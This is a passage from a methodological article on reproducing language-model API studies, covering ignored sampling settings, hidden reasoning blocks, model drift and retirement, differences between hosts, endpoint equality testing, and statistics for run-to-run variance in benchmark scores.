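|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 through Anthropic's API | Error |
| Claude Opus 4.7 through OpenRouter | Normal reply, setting ignored |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash through Google's API | Normal reply, setting ignored |
| GPT-5 models through OpenAI's API | Error |

A setting that the API silently ignores is harder to notice than an error. Suppose the contract-law researcher runs an old script that sends a temperature of 0 to Gemini 3.6 Flash. All 200 answers arrive and the paper reports "temperature 0", but the model ran at 1.0. Readers will expect a second run to score close to 82%, and a second team that gets a noticeably different score may wrongly conclude that Google has changed the model.

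The mistake would be worse in a study of temperature itself. A researcher who compared settings of 0, 0.5 and 1 on this model would find no difference and might report that temperature doesn't affect legal reasoning.

The reply may not show whether the service applied the temperature setting. OpenAI's standard reply format, for example, has no field for the temperature used. A researcher can test this by choosing a prompt with many good answers, such as a request for the name of a town, and sending it twenty times with the temperature at 0 and twenty times without the setting. If the setting works, the replies at temperature 0 should be much more uniform. If both groups vary equally, the service is probably ignoring the setting. If all forty replies name the same town, the test is inconclusive and needs a more open prompt.

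### Reasoning that researchers cannot read

According to AWS's *Extended thinking*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned the full reasoning it produced before answering, but Claude 4 models return only a summary, to prevent misuse. Customers who want the full text have to ask their account team. Another model writes the summary, and that model's instructions may change, so two teams could receive different summaries of similar reasoning.

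Since Opus 4.7, customers have had to request even the summary of the model's reasoning. By default, Claude returns a "thinking block" with no readable text, only a code called a signature. The researcher sends the signature back unchanged with the next message so that the model can use its earlier reasoning. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes two further limits. The API may refuse requests that push the model to reproduce its reasoning in the answer. The short notes that the model writes between uses of a tool, such as a search engine or a calculator, now also arrive in thinking blocks, so a researcher who records an agent's work with the default settings will have blank entries where those notes used to be.

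For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic also restricts each thinking block to the customer account that produced it and any linked accounts. If any other account sends the block, the API removes it before the model receives the conversation, and the request succeeds without the reasoning.

Suppose a model reads a long contract, works out in its hidden reasoning that two clauses conflict, searches for case law and then pauses for the next question. One team publishes the whole conversation, including the thinking blocks. A second team loads it into its own account and asks the next question. The model receives the contract, the visible text and the search results, but not its earlier reasoning about the two clauses. It may find the conflict again or miss it. By default, the reply doesn't show that the model had less information than before. Researchers can turn on a test feature in Anthropic's API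 that lists the removed blocks and the reason for each removal.

This restriction does not affect studies like the contract-law test, where each question starts a new conversation. In longer tasks, a second team can rerun the task from the start, with new reasoning from the model, but it can't resume the original conversation at, say, step ten with everything the model had at that point. The first team can do this from its own account, and could run such a check for the second team if asked, as long as Anthropic still serves the model.

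Anthropic also checks whether anything before a thinking block has changed. This interferes with a useful experiment in which researchers alter one sentence early in a conversation and keep everything else the same to see how the ending changes. On Fable 5.2, such a request returns an error unless the researcher lets the API discard the affected reasoning. The altered conversation then also lacks reasoning that the original had, so the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the sentence.

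On its support site, Anthropic links these restrictions to distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and says thinking blocks can contain private information. It first applied some of the restrictions to new accounts, where it saw the most distillation-related abuse. The account restriction also covers Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Anthropic's two reasons are plausible, but the rules contain no visible exception for a researcher who publishes a conversation so that others can check it.

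### What a researcher can still fix and record

Researchers still control most of what they send. To make a later repetition as close as possible, they can fix:

- the most specific model name available, and the route to it (the developer's own API, a cloud company or an intermediary);
- the full text of the instructions and messages, and the definitions of any tools;
- the level of reasoning effort, because defaults differ: it is medium on Claude Opus 5.5 but high on Claude Fable 5.2, so a script that omits the setting changes it when it changes the model;
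- the output limit, which on Claude also covers the hidden reasoning, so that a low limit can end a reply before any visible text appears;
- the answer format, where the API can enforce one;
- any automatic fallback to another model, which is best left off.

The last item matters because when Fable 5.2 declines a request, Anthropic can retry it on an older model if the customer has chosen this option. A score for "Fable 5.2" could then include answers from Claude Opus 4.8.

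The replies contain other details that nobody can reconstruct later. Researchers should save each reply exactly as it arrives, including thinking blocks that look empty, and the model name and identifier it contains. They should also record the time, the token counts, the reason generation stopped and the version of the provider's software library. A fingerprint is still worth saving where the API returns one. OpenAI also reports the service tier (the class of processing, such as standard or fast) that it used, which may differ from the one the script requested.

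A paper should report the temperature that took effect and explain how the researcher knows it. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the accurate entry is "fixed by Google at 1.0", even if the published script sets the temperature to 0.

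## How models change and disappear after a study

A team that repeats an API experiment a year later may be testing a different system, even if it sends the same requests. The provider may have changed the system while keeping the model's name, or the team may have picked a different host for the same open-weight model. If the provider has retired the model, the team has to use a successor or give up.

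### Changes behind an unchanged name

Drift is a change over time in how a model responds to the same prompts. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks. In one, they asked the models to think step by step and say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Researchers could avoid the change by requesting the March snapshot by name, but only while OpenAI served it.

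The first version of the paper tested only prime numbers, so the correct answer was always yes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that what a model can do (its capability) differs from what it does with a particular prompt (its behaviour). They tested the models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". On a test containing only primes, that switch looks like a collapse in mathematical skill. In most cases, neither version had done the divisions its answer described.

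Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites, and the figures above come from the expanded test. GPT-4 still did much worse in June than in March, probably because these composites were easier. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with a factor below 30, which are easier to recognise as composite, whereas more than half of all composites in the range that Chen and colleagues used are even. The March version recognised about 70% of the added composites and nearly all the primes, while the June version called almost every number composite.

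Much of the drop came from how the June version handled the instruction to think step by step. The average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4 because the June version answered only yes or no. Without the instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, a gap of about 9 points instead of 33. This supports the view that the change was mainly in behaviour. The distinction matters little to a team repeating a study, because the original prompt no longer gives the original result.

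The code-writing task shows how a change in format can look like a loss of skill. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as returned fell from 52.0% to 10.0%. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the June version had started adding text around the code, and that nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct. OpenAI acknowledged at the time that after an update "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse", in a statement quoted in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

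### Faults in the serving system

A provider can also change a model's answers by accident. According to Anthropic's incident report *Model output quality* (2025), a bug degraded a small percentage of replies from Claude Sonnet 4 between 5 August and 4 September 2025, with a larger effect from 29 August. A separate bug affected Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September, and Anthropic later found that it had also affected Claude Opus 3. The incident affected API customers as well as users of the Claude app.

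InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises Anthropic's later technical account of three overlapping faults. The first, a routing error, affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Misconfigured servers corrupted some output from Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and a compiler bug affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The causes were harder to find because Anthropic runs Claude on three types of hardware and the symptoms differed between them.

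If the contract-law researcher had sent all 200 questions to Sonnet 4 in that worst hour, and the routing error struck at random, it would have affected about 32 of them. Not every affected answer would have been wrong. A second team running the same script in October might get a higher score and suspect a mistake in the first study. The team could connect the difference to the incident only if the paper gave the date and time of the run.

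Tools built on top of a model can change while the API stays the same. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, the company traced complaints to three changes in its programming assistant and related products:

- On 4 March it lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium, and it reversed this on 7 April.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour.
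- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep replies short. In one evaluation, scores fell by 3% with this instruction, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

The model names, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, did not change during this period, and Anthropic says the API was unaffected. The results of a Claude Code study run in March 2026 may therefore differ from those of one run in May, but the problems should not have affected a study that queried the same models directly. Anthropic did not at first reproduce the problems in its own tests, so an outside researcher with one set of results would have been unlikely to identify them.

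### One open-weight model on several hosts

Companies that host the same open-weight model can offer quite different services. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied hosted models in the last quarter of 2025 using data from AI Ping, a service that routes requests to different hosts. Of the 29 hosts AI Ping listed, 23 offered DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices for popular models were mostly close to the developer's own, but speed, reliability and maximum input length varied considerably.

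Some differences between hosts can change a study's results even when the model is the same. Some hosts returned an empty reply or an error message but marked the request as successful, and a simple scoring script would count both as wrong answers. A host with a shorter input limit may be unable to process a long contract that another host accepts. Some hosts were slow on fewer than 0.3% of requests and others on almost 5%, so a script that gives up after a fixed time will lose more answers on the hosts that are slow more often.

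Several of the researchers work for the company behind AI Ping, which benefits if customers believe the choice of host matters. They disclose this, but have not published the threshold for a slow response or the raw request logs. They also did not test whether the hosts' answers were equivalent. A host may, for example, quantise a model (store its weights with fewer digits to save memory) and still sell it under the same name.

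### Comparing samples from two endpoints

An outsider can test whether two endpoints (API addresses that serve a model) give the same distribution of answers by collecting several replies to the same prompts from each. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It compares how similar replies are within each endpoint with how similar they are between the two:

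MMD = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2 E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are two replies from the first endpoint, b and b′ are two from the second, k measures how similar two replies are, and E is the average over many pairs.

Suppose a contract question has only two possible answers. Endpoint A returns "void" 70% of the time and "valid" 30% of the time, and endpoint B does the reverse. Let k be 1 if two replies match and 0 if they don't. Two replies from A match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and so do two replies from B. A reply from A matches one from B with probability 0.42. The MMD is therefore 0.58 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.42 = 0.32. If the endpoints had the same distribution, the MMD would be zero.

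Real samples also differ by chance, so the tester needs to know how large a gap chance alone would produce. One method is to pool all the replies and repeatedly split them at random into two groups. With ten replies from each endpoint in the proportions above, about 18% of the random splits give a gap at least as large as the observed one, so the observed gap is weak evidence of a difference between the endpoints. With 100 replies from each in the same proportions, almost none of the splits do.

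Longer replies rarely match exactly, so the test by Gao and colleagues counts the positions where two replies have the same token or character. In simulations with about ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for known changes such as quantisation and watermarking (adding a hidden pattern that marks text as machine-made). It was much worse at detecting a change from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic, so a pass does not prove two endpoints are identical.

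"Model Equality Testing" (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) reports tests run in summer 2024 on 31 endpoints from nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models. An endpoint passed if its outputs matched those of Meta's published weights at either full or 16-bit precision, and eleven failed. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did, although the test could not show what Perplexity had changed. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says the company did not see the work before publication.

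Differences between distributions only partly predict differences in scores. On a programming test, Gao and colleagues found a moderate correlation between the MMD and the gap in accuracy. The choice of k also determines which differences the test can detect. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same statistic to models that use tools. It counts two replies as matching if the prompts are of the same type and the model chooses the same tool, so it would miss a change that affected only the wording.

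For a closed-weight model, researchers can use earlier replies from the same endpoint as a reference in place of published weights. This is a good reason to archive raw outputs and collect several replies to at least some prompts.

### Monitoring an endpoint over time

Researchers can also check an endpoint regularly to detect when it changes. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a method that sends 800 short requests and stores a numerical summary of the replies. Unlike OpenAI's system fingerprint, it needs no cooperation from the provider. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes detecting changes from identifying which model an endpoint serves. A method for telling models apart can average over many replies to remove the variation within each model, but averaging may also remove the small shifts that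 would reveal a change in a single snapshot.

A cheaper method uses near-ties between tokens, which also make long answers hard to repeat. At a temperature of 0, most prompts produce the same first token every time. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, looked for exceptions by sending random one-token prompts three times each and keeping those that gave more than one answer. For these prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, after which only one of the two answers appears.

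To set up the test, the researchers record 50 replies to each of five such prompts. Each later check needs only three replies per prompt. Three identical replies to one prompt are weak evidence that the model has changed, because a model still equally likely to give either of two replies would give the same one three times in a quarter of checks. The method therefore averages the results over the five prompts.

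Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 inexpensive endpoints every day for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On 29 January 2026 the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B, even though the requested name included a version number and the original model's weights were public.

The method does not show what caused a change or whether it would affect a particular study's results. It also works best at temperatures near 0, which the newest Claude and Gemini models no longer allow customers to set.

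### Moving to a newer model

Once a model is gone, its successor is the obvious substitute. The two may get different questions right, even if their average scores are similar. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) measured this difference for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In July and August 2026, they sent 900 test items to each model 50 times, keeping every setting except the model name the same.

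The researchers used the 50 repetitions to estimate how often each model gets each item right. They counted an item as reliably better or worse if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant after correcting for the large number of items. An item that one model answers correctly 45 times out of 50 and the next model only 25 times would count as reliably worse. As a check, they shuffled the model labels 1,000 times and repeated the analysis each time. In at least 95% of the shuffles, no item met the criteria.

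| Upgrade | Type of test | Change in average score (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
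| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every upgrade raised scores on some items and lowered them on others. Going directly from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol reliably raised scores on 32 of the 300 items in the instruction test and reliably lowered them on 40. Most of these changes cancelled out, so the average fell by only 2 points.

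Running each model only once would have missed many of these changes. Xu and Wu picked one reply per item and model at random and compared the results with the full analysis. Of the 457 reliable changes across all the comparisons, 232 did not appear in the single replies because the two models' replies happened to be both right or both wrong. In another 18 cases, the single replies showed a change in the opposite direction.

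Part of the decline in GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the instruction test came from formatting. Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 under strict scoring, but the difference was only 0.04 points when Xu and Wu used the test's looser rule, which ignores certain surface features of the reply. The size of the drop depended on what the scoring script accepted, as it did with GPT-4's code in 2023.

These percentages are probably higher than they would be on arbitrary questions. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models were sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and rejected widely used ones that were too easy or too hard to show a change. They also studied only one company's models. Even so, a successor's score of 82% on the contract-law questions would not confirm the original result for individual questions. A researcher who used the model to label documents would need to compare the labels one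 by one, ideally while the provider still serves both models.

### Retirement

In March 2023 OpenAI gave users of Codex, its model for writing code, only a few days' notice that it would shut the model down. After protests, it offered researchers continued access through an application programme. That July, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that OpenAI kept its model snapshots available for only a few months.

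In a 2024 comment in *Nature Communications*, Tim Johnson and Nick Obradovich reported that they could no longer resubmit the prompts from one of their published studies because OpenAI had withdrawn the model, text-davinci-003 (recounted in Sarkar, 2026, *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*). Other researchers could still inspect the data and code but could not repeat the step that had produced the data.

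Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, estimated how often model retirement is likely to affect medical research. They used GPT-4o to extract model names from about 61,000 abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and looked up retirement dates for the 50 most common models. This gave 8,931 mentions of models in 5,242 papers. Commercial closed-weight models accounted for 77.7% of the mentions and open-weight models for 12.2%. The rest were products such as Microsoft Copilot, which have no public record of versions.

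In about 42% of the mentions, the model had a retirement date no later than two years after the paper's publication. In 256 cases, or 2.9%, the provider had already retired the model when the paper appeared. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accounts for 57 of these, which is a third of the papers that mentioned it. For models with a known retirement date, the median time from publication to retirement was 538 days, or about 18 months.

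Wolfrath and colleagues read only the abstracts, which often give less detail than the full papers. An abstract that mentions "GPT-4" doesn't show which snapshot the researchers used, and the analysis excluded abstracts that named only "ChatGPT" or "Claude". The 42% may also rise if GPT-4o, the second most common model, is given a retirement date. It had none when Wolfrath and colleagues compiled their list in July 2026, so they counted its 1,318 mentions as not at risk.

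The 42% measures lost opportunities to reproduce studies, not failed attempts. Most papers appeared while the model was still available, so another team could have repeated the work if it had acted quickly. Angermeir and colleagues found that model retirement had blocked some attempts to reproduce software engineering studies.

Wolfrath and colleagues treat open-weight models as having no retirement date. This is reasonable for models that researchers download, but access through a host can end much sooner. Sarkar tested how consistently open models identify the rules and conditions in a prompt, using a single commercial host between 30 May and 11 June 2026. When he sent new requests to all fifteen models named in the study on 17 August, the host had withdrawn ten, including four of the eight in his main ranking. It had withdrawn them in two batches, on 16 June and 15 July.

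Another team can still download the weights of open models such as Gemma 3 12B, so Sarkar's conclusion that nobody can re-examine the four withdrawn models in the ranking is too strong. That team would be testing a different service, however, and possibly different weights, since Sarkar could not verify which ones the host had been running.

Model retirement also prevented Sarkar from resolving an error in his own study. An earlier version had reported that DeepSeek's models were inaccessible. He later realised that his program timed out after 60 seconds, which is too short for some reasoning models, but by then he could no longer test the original model to confirm the cause. He withdrew the claim, but could still recheck much of the rest of the study because he had saved 293 of the models' outputs.

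### What preserved weights offer

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise covers several models that medical researchers have used but can no longer request in the ordinary way, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which appears in 172 of the papers Wolfrath and colleagues counted.

Anthropic's promise to keep the weights of retired models matters because no one could ever rerun a study on a model whose weights had been deleted. But the promise gives outside researchers no right to download the weights or send requests to a retired model. Anthropic would have to put the model back online or run the experiment itself. If it ran the experiment itself, readers would have to trust the company's account of a test of its own product.

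The weights alone also cannot recreate the original service. The faults of 2025 changed Claude's answers through routing, server configuration and a compiler, none of which is part of the weights. A close repetition would need the old serving software and settings, and preferably the same type of hardware. If Anthropic ran preserved weights on newer servers, the results would be much closer to the original than a successor model's, but small differences would still be hard to interpret.

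Johnson and Obradovich called for new methods of retiring AI systems that would keep them available for research. For closed-weight models, providers would have to promise access as well as storage, for example by running a standing programme that lets researchers query retired models. Researchers can preserve open-weight models themselves, and Wolfrath and colleagues recommend depositing the weights in a permanent archive alongside the paper, where the licence allows it.

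## Reporting results that vary between runs

No setting guarantees identical text from a commercial API, so a second team can hope to reproduce only the distribution of scores that the experiment would give over many runs. In *Randomness In Large Language Models*, Coqueret, Llull and colleagues (2026) used models to classify the sentiment of company filings and examined how the variation affected later regressions. They conclude that researchers should treat a model's outputs as draws from a distribution, not as fixed measurements. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) applies the same idea to repeating its own experiment, which sent 320 requests to two dated OpenAI snapshots. Its analysis of the stored replies can be repeated exactly, but new requests would give "a new sample, not a replication".

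A paper therefore needs to report how much its score could vary. The usual method comes from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which applied standard survey statistics to language-model tests. It treats test items as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible items.

### The standard error of an accuracy

Suppose a test has n items, the model answers each one K times, and it has a probability pᵢ of getting item i right on any one run. The score then varies for two reasons:

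- The model's answers to one item vary. A single answer, marked 1 or 0, has a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is 0 if the model always gives the same result and 0.25 if it is equally likely to be right or wrong. Averaging K independent answers divides this by K. Call the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over all items W, the variance within items.
- Some items are harder than others. Call the variance of the pᵢ around their mean B, the variance between items. Extra runs do not reduce it.

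The variance of one item's average score is B + W/K. Averaging over n independently chosen items divides this by n, and the standard error is the square root:

SE = √[(B + W/K) / n]

On a test of 200 items, a model might answer each of 100 items correctly with probability 0.9 and each of the other 100 with probability 0.5, giving an expected accuracy of 70%. Each item's probability pᵢ is 0.2 away from the mean, so the variance between items, B, is 0.2² = 0.04. The average variance within items, W, is (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 2 = 0.17. With one run, the standard error is √((B + W) / 200) = √(0.21 / 200) = 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points.

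That figure applies to a claim about new items, such as contract-law questions in general. Rerunning the same 200 items adds no variation from the choice of items, so B drops out and the standard error is √[W / (nK)], or 2.9 points for one run. Both teams' scores vary, so the difference between them has a standard error of √2 × 2.9, or 4.1 points. If each team runs the items once, their scores will therefore differ by up to about 8 points 95% of the time through sampling alone. With ten runs each, that limit falls to about 2.6 points.

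| Runs per team | Requests per team | Standard error for new items (points) | Standard error for the same items (points) | 95% range for the gap between two teams using the same items (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 600 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

More runs keep narrowing the range for a rerun, but the error for new items never falls below the 1.4 points that come from B, and only more items can reduce that part.

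*New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, calls accuracy on the fixed items "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on the wider pool "generalized accuracy". In one example, a group of models averaged about 83% both on questions about small tables and on questions about whether an argument is valid. The models answered each table question more consistently, but the table questions differed more from one another. A rerun of the same table questions should therefore come closer to its first score than a rerun of the argument questions would, even though the published averages are the same.

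A common mistake is to treat all the answers as independent. Ten runs of the example give 2,000 answers, and the simple formula √(0.7 × 0.3 / 2,000) gives a standard error of 1.0 point. That is too small for new items and slightly too large for a rerun of the same items. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the error with 16 models and five runs of 99 programming problems. Intervals that pooled all the answers were typically about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the same problems. With correct intervals for new problems, the data could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking.

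The formula also assumes that items are independent, but ten questions about the same contract are closer to one independent item than to ten. Miller shows how to correct for such groups, and on one reading test the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, add that error bars based on the normal distribution are inadequate for small tests and advise against using them with fewer than a few hundred items. The 200-item example is near that limit.

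Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose setting margins in advance for deciding whether a second result agrees with the first, for instance two standard deviations around the reported mean. The margin should also depend on the number of runs. If each team runs the test once, a margin of two standard deviations of a single run's score would reject about 16% of repetitions in which nothing had changed. If each team averages ten runs, a real shift of 4 points would usually pass as agreement under the same margin, which is 5.8 points in the example.

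### What a single seeded run hides

A working seed only reproduces one sample. If a model's expected accuracy is 70% but one run happens to score 74%, repeating that run with the same seed would give 74% every time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls fixing the seed brittle because it works only on exactly the same model.

A single run also cannot separate B from W. For answers marked right or wrong, the two always add up to the accuracy times the error rate, here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. One run can estimate that total and therefore the error for new items. But a model that always gets the same 140 items right and the other 60 wrong has the same total with W equal to zero. Its reruns would match exactly, while those in the example would differ by up to 8 points. Runs can differ much more on a single long task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business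 software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense task in one run and 0.10 in another.

Lowering the temperature does not solve the problem, even on models that still allow it. Miller advises against it unless the study is about low temperature, because it can change the score. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right varies evenly across them from one third to one, for an average score of 67%. At temperature 0, it always gives the answer it was more likely to give, and its score rises to 75%.

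Setting the temperature to 0 can also lower the score without making it more consistent between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran programming agents ten times each on 500 software problems. One agent solved 31.4% of them at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at 0, and the standard deviation between runs was 1.0 point in both cases.

### Comparing two models item by item

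Two models that answer the same items tend to find the same ones hard. An analysis that compares only their average scores ignores this and overstates the uncertainty. A paired comparison subtracts one model's score from the other's on each item and computes the standard error from those differences. For models X and Y:

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

The covariance is positive when the same items tend to be easy or hard for both models, so the differences vary less than they would if the scores were unrelated. In the 200-item example, if both models have the same chance of success on each item, pairing removes B completely and leaves only the variation between runs.

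The table below shows the smallest difference that is significant at the 5% level. The last column gives Wang's figures for typical pairs of models on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems.

| Method | 200-item example (points) | HumanEval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 9.0 | 11 |
| Paired, one run | 8.1 | 8 |
| Unpaired, averaged over runs (ten in the example) | 4.7 | 8 |
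| Paired, averaged over runs (ten in the example) | 2.6 | 2–4 |

Pairing and averaging work best together because each removes a different part of the variation. Much of what remains after pairing usually comes from variation in the model's own answers. Wang examined many tests and found that, at temperatures between 0.7 and 1, this variation tended to be larger than the variation due to the choice of items.

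Zhou and colleagues seem to find the opposite. On their programming problems, even unlimited repetition would narrow the interval for a typical model's score by only 14%, and by 23% at most. But they measured each model's score separately, so their intervals include the differences in problem difficulty that pairing would cancel. They also used a temperature of 0.3, and about 80% of their problems had the same result in all five runs. In the 200-item example, where half the items are coin flips, unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by 56%. The newest Claude and Gemini models run at a fixed temperature of 1, so their answers may vary more than those Zhou and colleagues measured.

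In Miller's example of a paired comparison with 198 items, the smallest difference that a study would detect 80% of the time falls from 13.2 to 7.5 points when the number of runs rises from one to ten. The calculation has a small error in the covariance term, and the correct figures are about 12.9 and 6.8. Either way, ten runs on 198 items are not enough to establish a 3-point lead.

To pair the results, a second team needs the item-level scores, because two published averages don't show which items each model got right.

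### Variation from the prompt and the judge

Reruns use the same prompt and the same judge (a second language model that many studies use to mark the answers), so they don't measure how much the score depends on the prompt's wording or the choice of judge. Either choice can shift all the scores together, and adding more runs or items does not reduce that shift.

Suppose that in the 200-item example, switching between equally reasonable prompts moves the score with a standard deviation of 2 points, and switching between judges moves it by 3. After ten runs, the formula gives a standard error of 1.7 points. Adding the variation from prompts and judges raises it to √(1.7² + 2² + 3²), or about 4. A second team that reuses the same prompt and judge will probably get a similar score, since those choices shift both teams' results by the same amount. Both scores could still be unusual among those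 that other reasonable prompts and judges would have given.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured the sources of this variation in a safety test. Three judge models rated 141 responses from four other models, using five versions of the prompt and eight repetitions. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score. Disagreement between judges over particular responses added 16.7%, and differences in how the judges reacted to the prompt versions added 12.4%. Variation between identical repetitions contributed less than 0.5%, so rerunning one judge would have revealed almost none of the uncertainty. Across the paper's safety and political-ideology applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small.

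How much the prompt affects results varies widely between tests. In Messing's multiple-choice test, which needed no judge, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four versions of the prompt. The shift of up to 76 points that Baltes and colleagues cite is an extreme case. Researchers can't know in advance how much the prompt will affect their own study, so Messing recommends a small pilot that varies the prompt and the judge together.

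Averaging over several judges makes the result depend less on any one of them, but the result can still be wrong. The judges could all be too lenient, which only a comparison with human ratings or known answers would reveal.

### How many runs, and at what cost

Miller recommends increasing the number of runs per item until the average variance between runs of the same item, divided by the number of runs, is much smaller than the variance between items. After that, more runs barely improve an estimate for new items. If the items' probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly from 0 to 1, two runs cut the variance of the estimate by a third compared with a single run, four by half and six by five ninths. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also set no fixed number of runs and base it on the uncertainty a researcher observes.

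Other recommendations differ mainly because the studies measure different things. *Where Does the Noise Come From?* (Żatuchin, 2026) studied how models rank brands and found that adding languages and models improved reliability far more than repeating a prompt. *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) needed a stable rating for each image, so it could not rely on averaging over many items. It rated one image 5,000 times and chose the number of runs at which the error curve looked flat. That choice is a judgement, because the error keeps falling in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of runs.

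| Source | Purpose | Recommended runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Estimate B and W before the main study | 2–3 | 2–3 times a single run |
| Żatuchin | Rank brands reliably | Little gain after 5 | 5 times a single run |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | Detect a 2-point difference between agents | 9 per agent | About 1.9 billion tokens per agent |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | Detect a 1-point difference between agents | 36 per agent | About 7.7 billion tokens per agent |
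| *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* | Get a stable mean rating of one image | 50 per image | 50 requests per image |
| Messing | Reduce the error of a safety score | 1 for each of 9 prompt–judge pairs | 9 times a single run |

The token figures come from the total that Bjarnason and colleagues report, 25.58 billion tokens for 120 runs, or about 213 million per run. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, detecting a 2-point difference between two agents would cost about $3,800, and detecting a 1-point difference about $15,300. Their calculation includes only the variation between runs on the same 500 problems, so a statistically significant difference might not hold on new problems.

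Messing's design, with three prompts, three judges and no repetition, cut the standard error by 49%. Using all five prompts and eight repetitions reduced it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the cost of the basic design.

When new items are expensive, Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the best number of runs within a fixed budget:

K* = √[(W / B) × (cost of a new item / cost of one answer)]

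If a lawyer charges $5 to write and check a question and each answer costs 5 cents, the best number of runs in the 200-item example is about 21. For the programming problems, where W is much smaller than B, it would be about 5 at the same prices. The formula minimises the error for new items, so a team that only wants to make a rerun on the same items more precise should spend its money on more runs.

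Even a small pilot gives a usable estimate of W if the researcher keeps the item-level scores. Estimating W from the spread of the total scores works badly with few runs. Wang simulated five runs of 100 coin-flip items and found that estimates based on the five totals had about 500 times the variance of estimates based on how much the answers to each item varied.

### When the model itself has changed

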